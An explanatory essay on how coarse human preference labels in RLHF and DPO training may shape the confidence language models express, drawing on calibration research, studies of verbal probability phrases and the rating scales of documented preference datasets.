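# How coarse human uncertainty in preference labels shapes the confidence language models express

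## What are preference labels, and how could they affect a model's confidence?

A preference label records a person's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers of language models pay people, called raters, to compare or score large numbers of a model's responses, and use the resulting labels to tune the model toward the kind of response people choose. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It comes fairly late in training, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and after fine-tuning that teaches it to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF largely contributes style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers,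 a newer kind of training, does more to improve mathematics and code.

How sure an answer sounds is partly style. "It was 1482" and "I think it was 1482" make the same claim with different confidence, and a rater comparing them may only slightly prefer one. Raters usually record that preference as a coarse label, with between two and nine possible values, and training often keeps only which response won. Models might learn from this to sound surer than they should, or to express only a few levels of confidence. Whether coarse labels really cause either problem depends on how the ratings are processed and used in training.

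### From one rater's choice to a tuned model

Suppose somebody asks a model when Euclid's *Elements* first appeared in print, and the model produces a plain response ("It first appeared in print in 1482") and a hedged one ("I think it was 1482, but I'm not certain"). Both give the correct date. A rater comparing them half remembers the date, likes the directness of the plain response and sees some merit in the caution of the hedged one. If asked, she would put the chance that the plain response is better at 60%. The form asks her to pick one, and she picks the plain one. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not her 60% estimate.

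In practice this happens many thousands of times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the model whose training recipe later work followed. The team hired about 40 contractors, collected comparisons on some 33,000 prompts, and had the contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks up into pairs like the Euclid one, with six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine.

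No team of raters could judge every response a model produces during training, so developers train a stand-in, the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of text. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

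$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. This is the reward gap, and Ouyang and colleagues interpret it as the log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 0.41 means 60%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

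Training adjusts the scores to make the log loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. For the Euclid pair, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on a single label pushes the gap as wide as the network can make it, however doubtful the rater was. If a hundred raters judged the same pair and 60 of them chose the plain response, the 40 dissenting labels would push against a wider gap. The total loss would then be smallest at a gap of 0.41, where the model gives the plain response a probability of 60%, matching the raters' split.

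Preference datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public contest in which 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average, so their win rates can be read directly from the results. In preference data for training, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. If 60% of people would prefer one response to another, the reward model has to infer that figure from similar pairs. Much of the dispute over whether coarse labels distort training or only add noise depends on how well it can do this.

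Sun and colleagues also explain what the formula assumes about raters. In their interpretation, each response has a fixed true value, each rater perceives that value with a personal bias, and the perceived values fully determine the rater's choice. All the randomness comes from which rater is selected, and the biases have the same spread on every prompt. This interpretation doesn't allow for a single rater wavering, although Sun and colleagues note that the same formula can be derived by putting the randomness into the comparison itself.

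With a reward model in hand, developers let the language model answer fresh prompts, score the answers, and shift the model toward text that scores well. A penalty keeps it near its starting point. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, the version that existed before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

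$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The tuned model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the plain and the hedged response about Euclid, and the reward gap between them is accurately learned as 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model picks the plain one 60% of the time when it gives either, which matches the raters' choices. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same labels and reward model, it picks the plain one 98% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response.

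Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO scores each response by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the response has become since tuning began, and applies the Bradley–Terry log loss to the scores in each pair. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

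### What it means for a model to be too sure

The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level:

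$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

To measure departures from it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of those that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). It gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

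The model in this example was 15 points overconfident on the larger group and 5 points underconfident on the smaller one, but the ECE combines the sizes of these gaps and ignores their direction. A high ECE is therefore not enough to show that a model is overconfident, a limitation that *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) also points out. Showing that requires the signed difference between average confidence (78% here) and average accuracy (71%).

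Overconfidence is also separate from confidence clustering, the bunching of a model's stated confidence on a few values or phrases. Dai and Wang (2026) study this as "confidence discretization" in *Beyond 0–100*. A model that gets 71 answers in 100 right and says "71% sure" every time has an ECE of zero and is not overconfident, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) base their criticism of ECE in *Re-Examining Calibration* largely on this possibility. A model can also be overconfident without clustering, for example if it uses every value from 50% to 99% and is 15 points too high at each.

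Researchers measure a language model's confidence in two ways. One is token probability. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. The other is verbalized confidence, which the model writes out for the reader. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to add phrases such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers. The two measures can differ. For example, a model might give "1482" a token probability of 0.7 and still write that it is certain.

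Token probability is also an imperfect measure of belief. "1482" and "in the year 1482" are the same answer, but the model divides probability between them because they are different strings, and longer strings tend to be less probable. For such reasons, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) treats token probability as partly a measure of fluency. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways of computing it, some of which correct for length. It is also unclear how verbalized confidence arises inside the model. It may simply be a readout of the token probabilities, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes as a first-order account, or the model may evaluate afresh how well the answer fits the question.

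The difference between a model's wording and its token probabilities matters for preference labels because raters see only the words. A rater can directly favour "I'm certain" over "I think", but cannot see that the model gave an answer a probability of 0.7. Tuning on the labels still changes token probabilities, because it makes some texts more likely and others less likely. The same labels could therefore leave a model's wording cautious and its token probabilities extreme, or the reverse.

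### Doubt about the better response and doubt about the truth

The rater's 60% in the Euclid example is a case of preference uncertainty. Preference uncertainty is doubt about which of two responses is better, either within one rater or as disagreement among several. Answer uncertainty is doubt about whether a given answer is true. Preference uncertainty is generally not a proxy for answer uncertainty.

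Suppose a model gives two responses when asked for the capital of Australia. One is the single word "Canberra", and the other is a friendly paragraph that names Canberra and explains why it isn't Sydney. Raters could easily split evenly between them, even though none of them doubts that the capital is Canberra. A graded label, which records how strong or how certain a judgement is, would accurately put this pair near 50%. But a model that learned from that label to write "probably Canberra" would have learned something false about its own knowledge. So recording preference uncertainty more accurately does not automatically make a model's doubt about its answers better founded.

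Preference labels are often uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters can disagree because they don't know the facts, have different tastes or are rushing. Even when they agree, the answer they prefer may be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense.

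The meaning of a split among raters depends on what the developers wanted from them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who give evidence about a fact from raters who give evidence about what a community believes or prefers. A 60–40 split over whether a date is right reflects error, because the question has one answer, and Coyne thinks that recording only the majority view may be defensible. But if raters are asked whether a joke offends people, the developers are trying to learn the split itself, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record.

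When two responses differ in how sure they sound, as in the Euclid pair, a rater's doubt about the answer becomes doubt about which response is better. If she doesn't know whether 1482 is right, she can't tell whether the unhedged response is justified in sounding sure. If coarse labels affect verbalized confidence, they most likely do so through pairs like this.

### The chain from label to tone

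The hypothesis that coarse labels damage a model's expression of confidence is a chain, and each link could fail on its own:

1. Raters have graded doubt. They are surer about some pairs than about others, and could report the difference if somebody asked.
2. The label discards that doubt. A 60% lean and a 99% conviction enter training as the same record.
3. The reward model learns gaps that are too large or misdirected. A 60% pair might get a gap of 3 instead of 0.41, or the gap might follow the certainty of the wording instead of the quality of the response.
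4. The tuned model speaks with too much confidence, or with confidence that is too uniform.

Reward gaps that are too large would harm a model differently from gaps that favour the wrong response. In the formula for the tuned model, doubling every reward gap has exactly the same effect as halving $\beta$, so gaps that are all too large make the model favour the highest-scoring response more strongly. That can push token probabilities toward the extremes and reduce the variety of phrasing, but it does not in itself favour confident wording. If hedged responses won most of their comparisons, inflated gaps would make the model hedge *more*. Coarse labels can raise verbalized confidence only if the slight preferences they exaggerate favour the confident response more often than not.

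There are three main rival explanations. The first is that raters dislike hedging, no matter how finely the labels record their preferences. The second is that optimization itself drives models to extremes, either through a small $\beta$ or through right-or-wrong rewards, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out do not penalize guessing. The third is that models retain biases from pretraining, such as a bias toward numbers that are common in the training text, which Dai and Wang raise as a possibility.

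## How do people express uncertainty in words and categories?

The worry about coarse labels assumes that raters have finer degrees of doubt than they can record on the form. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside machine learning. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors often have to say how likely something is, and they usually choose from a short list of phrases. Psychologists have measured what readers take those phrases to mean, and how much information a speaker loses by using a few categories instead of a number.

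### One phrase, many readings

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the board that issued it. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65% in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

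Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a table of phrases and odds. Their first version had 11 steps, but they dropped it because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't pick up on them from the words anyway. The second version had five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. The table never became official. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision.

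A later survey of the same community found that some phrases have a fairly settled meaning. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who assigned odds to phrases in steps of ten points. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Of 41 expressions, 16 met this threshold, including "probably" and "unlikely". "Possibly" did not, with answers spread from about 10% to 80%, and neither did "serious possibility", for which the answers had two separate peaks.

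Patients vary at least as much as analysts. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) pooled studies in which laypeople put numbers on phrases about illness and side effects. The averages are close to the analysts' figures, but individual answers cover most of the scale.

| Phrase | Analysts' most common answer (Wark) | Analysts within 10 points of it | Laypeople's average (Andreadis and colleagues) | Lowest and highest individual answers |
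|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | – | – | 84% | 20–100% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | 72% | – |
| Probable, probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 20–100% |
| Possible, possibly | 50% | 53% | 43% | – |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 18% | 0–85% |
| Rare | – | – | 10% | 0–80% |

The European Commission's rules for medicine leaflets define a "rare" side effect as one with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Laypeople in these studies estimated the probability at about 10% on average, at least a hundred times the defined level.

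Even a single reader usually attaches a range of probabilities to a phrase. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, described that range with a membership function, which gives each probability a value from 0 (the phrase doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). To estimate the function, they showed people pairs of probabilities, drawn as wheels of chance, and asked which one the phrase described better and by how much. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that the median range was about 10 points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 points wide for "possible". People also have many ways to express degrees of doubt but no shared scale. In another experiment, 20 people who could choose their own words used 111 different phrases for 11 wheel settings.

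### Why the same phrase moves

How people interpret an uncertainty phrase depends partly on the event it describes. The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, so they should have an unusually firm idea of the word. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which weather forecasters interpreted "chance" in medical statements. They read it as 39% on average when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and as 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Sprains are common and such reactions to flu shots are rare, and the forecasters seem to have combined the word's meaning with what they already expected. Similarly, a rater who thinks a date is right would probably hear more confidence in "probably 1482" than a rater who thinks it is wrong.

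The probability a phrase conveys also depends on the situation. People gave the same French phrases higher probabilities when the phrases referred to a child passing a test than to a child failing one. Medical phrases sometimes suggest higher probabilities when the outcome is worse, though the effect of severity is hard to separate from that of base rates because serious illnesses also tend to be rarer. Listeners generally interpret a phrase as closer to 50% than the speaker intended.

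The wording also has a direction, which is partly independent of how high the probability is. "There is a chance" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is uncertain" draws attention to it not happening. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), a lecture reviewing several decades of this research, describes an experiment with two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a separate group heard that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said that the first forecaster, whose "possible" had pointed toward that outcome, was more right.

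A phrase can change people's decisions by drawing attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. Teigen reports that people will try a treatment with "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants and found that people thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

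Teigen also reports a study in which 79% of participants called it "likely" that a highway would cost between 100 and 110 million dollars, although the chart they were shown gave that range only a 16% chance. Few of them said "likely" about the upper or lower tail, which had the same 16% chance. They seem to have used the word for the most typical outcome, whatever its probability. In another study, people found the plain statement that Jack has two cars more believable than the statement that it is *certain* he has two cars. Mentioning certainty suggests that somebody might have doubted the claim, so a statement can sound most certain when it doesn't mention confidence at all.

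Some institutions have tried to standardize these words by assigning them numerical ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as more than 90%, "likely" as more than 66%, "unlikely" as less than 33% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. But official scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them and lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO.

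Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how well the IPCC's definitions of phrases such as "very likely" work. They gave 223 volunteers sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors intended. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the official table, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each phrase. Without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the official minimum, and a quarter of readers put it under 70%. Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing the range beside the phrase moved the median to 90% and cut the share of readings outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

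Results were worse for the low phrases. When they appeared without numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". That result may exaggerate the problem, because the experimenters had rewritten some sentences to balance the design. One read that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and some readers may have lost track of the negatives.

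### Numerical answers are coarse too

Asking people for a number removes the problem of interpreting words, but most people still answer on a coarse scale. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts. Forecasters could enter any whole percentage, yet 49% of the entries were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. If they had used all 101 values equally, those shares would have been about 11% and 10%.

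An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because it can mean either that the chances are even, as with a coin toss, or that the person has no idea. Wark's survey could not separate the two because it recorded the average when a respondent marked several adjacent values. It would have recorded Kent's view that "possible" covers everything from 10% to 90% as 50%.

In an experiment by Wallsten and Budescu, participants judged whether statements about geography, history and population were true, and stated their confidence in words in one session and in numbers in another. They used the middle of the numerical scale more often than the middle of the verbal one. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that 50% is a convenient place to put a vague opinion, because nobody can call it wrong afterwards. With the middle answers left out, participants were more overconfident in words than in numbers. If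 Wallsten and Budescu are right, some of the apparent caution in the numerical answers was reluctance to commit to an answer.

### What rounding costs

To say how much information coarse answers lose, researchers need a score for probability statements. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. A forecaster who gives an event 60% scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

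$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable because nobody can know which way an uncertain event will go. The second is the penalty for reporting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. It is zero only when $q = p$, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

Now suppose a calibrated forecaster, whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, has to use a scale with equal steps of width $w$ and reports the midpoint of whichever step the true figure falls in. The distance $u$ between the true figure and the midpoint is anywhere from $-w/2$ to $w/2$, so the average extra cost is

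$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} u^2\,du = \frac{w^2}{12}$$

The loss from rounding is 0.021 with two steps, 0.009 with three and 0.002 with seven. These losses are 12.5%, 5.6% and 1.0% of the forecaster's expected score without rounding, which is 1/6, or about 0.167. When rounding to the nearest ten points, the loss is less than 0.001. Going from two steps to seven removes most of the loss, and finer steps reduce it only slightly more.

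The forecaster stays calibrated under this kind of rounding. On the two-step scale, she says 75% about everything she thinks is more likely than not, and 75% of those things happen. If she had to say 0% or 100% instead, the extra penalty would be 1/12, or 0.083, four times as large, and she would be 25 points overconfident on the forecasts she called certain. So whether a coarse scale produces overconfidence depends largely on the number assigned to each category. The same question arises when training treats a slight preference as a win.

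Friedman and colleagues did this rounding with real forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions asked between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a given date. They moved each forecast to the midpoint of a step on one of four scales. The two-step scale represented phrases like "we believe", which mean little more than that something is probably true. The three-step scale represented low, moderate and high confidence. The other two scales had seven steps each, one with equal steps and the other following the official US intelligence scale of 2015, which has narrow steps at the ends ("almost certain" starts at 95%) and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely". For each question, they calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened the group's Brier score. The table gives the averages.

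| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Official seven steps | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The untrained forecasters' losses are close to the 12.5%, 5.6% and 1.0% in the worked example. The match is partly luck, since real forecasts aren't spread evenly (19% of the entries in the whole dataset were exactly 0 or 100). But it suggests that the simple formula gives roughly the right loss for ordinary people.

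The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look large partly because they are percentages of very small numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, for a score of 0.0004. On the two-step scale, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is over 150 times worse. A few questions like this can dominate an average. Their median loss was 142% with two steps and 10% with seven equal steps, still far more than other people lost, so coarse scales reduce accuracy most for the people whose judgements contain the most information.

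The ends of the scale were an exception for ordinary forecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded these forecasters' most extreme answers to the midpoint of the top or bottom of seven equal steps (about 93% or 7%), scores got worse on average but slightly better on the median question. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, both the average and the median improved. Ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident when they were nearly certain, and rounding their answers away from certainty corrected some of that.

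The same data give some idea of how many levels of confidence people have. For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of steps to which forecasts could be rounded without making the scores detectably worse. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters. For a man of average age and skill who was not a superforecaster, the study's regression gives an estimate between three and four. He may have only a few levels of confidence, but the method can't establish this. It detects smaller losses in people who made more forecasts, so it underestimates the number of levels for someone who answered few questions. Wallsten and Budescu instead describe an opinion as a vague range that a person narrows to a single value when a task requires one. On that view, the person isn't choosing among a few fixed levels, but the last digit of an answer may still be close to arbitrary.

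The number of levels people can use also varies. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and gave some an hour of training in probability. In the regression, which held forecasting skill constant, training was associated with about 0.65 more levels and teamwork with about 0.5 more. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to ask raters for probabilities, but the forecasters were volunteers who saw how their questions turned out.

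### The case for words and short scales

Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should add numbers to their words. Their experiment leaves out the loss from misread words, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean exactly the midpoint of its step, which real readers don't. Misreading can easily add more loss than having few categories does. If a speaker means 90% by "very likely" and the reader understands 70%, the formula above gives an extra loss of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, more than 20 times the average loss from rounding to seven equal steps.

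Yet people do surprisingly well when they make decisions from words. In an experiment Wallsten and Budescu describe, participants bid on lotteries whose odds they saw as numbers, as pictures or in phrases they had supplied themselves. Participants won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words. In a follow-up, one person saw the odds and described them to another, who placed the bids, and average winnings were the same with words as with numbers. Wallsten and Budescu's explanation is that listeners treat other people's numbers as vague too, and that they overestimate the odds from some phrases and underestimate them from others, so the errors largely cancel in the average. Individual decisions still varied more with words, so the equal averages are less reassuring where a single misreading matters, as it may have in Kent's case.

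In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu cite, 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, because it is easier and more natural. But 70% preferred to receive numbers from others, and about a third wanted to give words but receive numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 patient samples, most patients also wanted numbers, alone or together with words.

Kent gave up his 11 steps because of the risk of false precision. Contrary to their expectation, Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters who more often used values other than multiples of ten did not have more usable levels, once the regression took account of skill and effort. Typing 63% instead of 60% is therefore no sign of finer judgement. Speakers who use a word like "probably" at least don't claim more than they know, and as Teigen argues, such words can also convey a recommendation or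 a warning that a bare percentage leaves out.

Budescu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the seven phrases, prints a numerical range beside each one, and narrows the range when the evidence allows. One IPCC finding might then be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". When they gave readers narrower ranges, the readers' estimates of what the authors meant also narrowed.

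## What do raters record, and what does training discard?

Several of the best-documented preference datasets let raters grade their preference as well as choose a response. Developers discard most of that gradation when they turn the answers into training data.

### Six scales and what became of the answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used one of the oldest and finest scales. They collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and for each pair a rater marked on a 9-point scale how confident she was that one summary was better than the other. These ratings recorded preference uncertainty directly, but the loss used only which summary won, so a tentative choice counted as much as a confident one.

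The confidence ratings were informative. For each rater, Stiennon and colleagues worked out the confidence level above which they could expect her labels to match their own 80% of the time. They set separate levels presumably because raters used the confidence scale differently. Labels below a rater's level were less useful for training, which suggests that raters had some idea when they were unsure.

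Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had raters compare long answers that cited web pages. The options were "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". For training, the team merged "much better" with "better" and gave ties a soft label of 50%. Raters could also record a good deal about an answer's uncertainty by marking whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. The team did not use this information in the final reward model. They tried training the model to predict some of it as well, but couldn't significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. That test is limited because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it would not show whether the reward gaps had become more realistic.

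For InstructGPT, raters gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the responses to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. A ranking also doesn't record how much better one response is than another. In a ranking of nine responses, first place over second and first place over ninth each count as one win.

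Later datasets record the strength of the preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". Meta treated the top two ratings as the same and discarded comparisons that received the other two. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that kept some of the gradation, Llama 2 and Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

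| Dataset | What raters could record | What the loss used | What a slight preference became |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Confidence on a 9-point scale | The winner | A full win |
| WebGPT | Five options, including "Equally good" | The winner, or 50% for a tie | A full win, or 50% if the rater chose "Equally good" |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine responses, with ties | The winner of each untied pair | A full win, or nothing if the rater marked a tie |
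| Llama 2 | Four strengths, the lowest being "negligibly better" | The winner, with a wider reward gap required for stronger preferences | A win with a small required gap |
| Llama 3 | Four strengths, the lowest being "marginally better" | The winner, for the top two strengths only | Nothing |
| HelpSteer2 | Strength of preference | The winner, with a weight of 1, 2 or 3 | A win with a third of the top weight |

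The rater's 60% preference for the plain response about Euclid would therefore have counted as 100% in the summary data, as 100% or 50% in WebGPT, and not at all in Llama 3.

### Why developers discard gradation

InstructGPT's raters skipped prompts when the task was very unclear, and they were generally instructed to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. These rules are sensible, but they leave the most uncertain judgements unrecorded. Time also limits what raters record. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes on average, and Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster.

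Developers merge strengths mainly because the Bradley–Terry loss accepts only wins and losses. To use "slightly better", a developer has to assign it a number, and Afsharrad and colleagues point out that existing methods offer no principle for choosing one, such as whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. The number may also need retuning whenever the scale changes. Merging strengths avoids this choice, although some loss functions can learn the values from data.

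Ties and near-ties cause a different problem, since DPO needs a winner and a loser in every pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping near-ties in the training data. In their translation experiments, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a human translation. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores to make a near-tie, counting the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner. Training on the clear pairs alone gave better translations than training on both kinds, at almost every distance from the starting model. The same happened with summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset.

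This seems to justify Llama 3's rule, but Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate. The two results are compatible, because a rater who is only slightly confident still picks the better summary more often than not, while Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the closest pairs they could find. Chen and colleagues also measured the quality of the tuned model's output, not how well a reward model predicted choices. When they changed the DPO loss to treat ties as ties, adding the near-ties no longer did any harm, so their experiment is better evidence against labelling a near-tie as a win than against keeping it.

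Merging slight preferences with strong ones trains the model as if a 60% preference were certain. Dropping them avoids this exaggeration but leaves the model without labels that show how to score close pairs. Two responses that differ only in how sure they sound will often be a close pair. If developers drop such pairs, whatever the model learns about hedging has to come from pairs that also differ in other ways, such as length or correctness.

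Some pipelines avoid close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen2, whose developers sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred for DPO.

The last thing lost is disagreement between raters. In both the summary project and InstructGPT, most comparisons had a single rater. Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many labelled pairs as possible, and Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. With one rater per pair, nobody observes a 60–40 split. When several people rate a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. If 60% of raters would choose the plain response about Euclid, a majority of three independent raters would choose it 65% of the time.

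The case for majority votes is that they remove mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs several people had judged, taking the most common label from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after they discussed the cases. Some of the increase after discussion may reflect deference to a persuasive colleague, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from things people had overlooked or understood differently, rather than from fixed differences in taste.

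### What "slightly better" means

Even if developers kept every step of the scale, they would still have to know what the steps mean. "Slightly better" can mean at least three things: that the difference in quality is small, that the rater isn't sure which response is better, or that she expects other people to disagree.

The size of the difference between two responses, a rater's confidence in her choice, and agreement among raters often go together, but they don't have to. If two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, the difference is small, but the rater is certain and everybody would agree with her. If one response dates the first printed Euclid to 1482 and the other to 1492, the difference is large because one is right and the other is wrong, but a rater who doesn't know the date has little confidence in her choice. If one reply to a grieving user is brisk and the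 other is warm, a rater may strongly prefer the warm one, be sure of her preference, and still expect many people to prefer the other.

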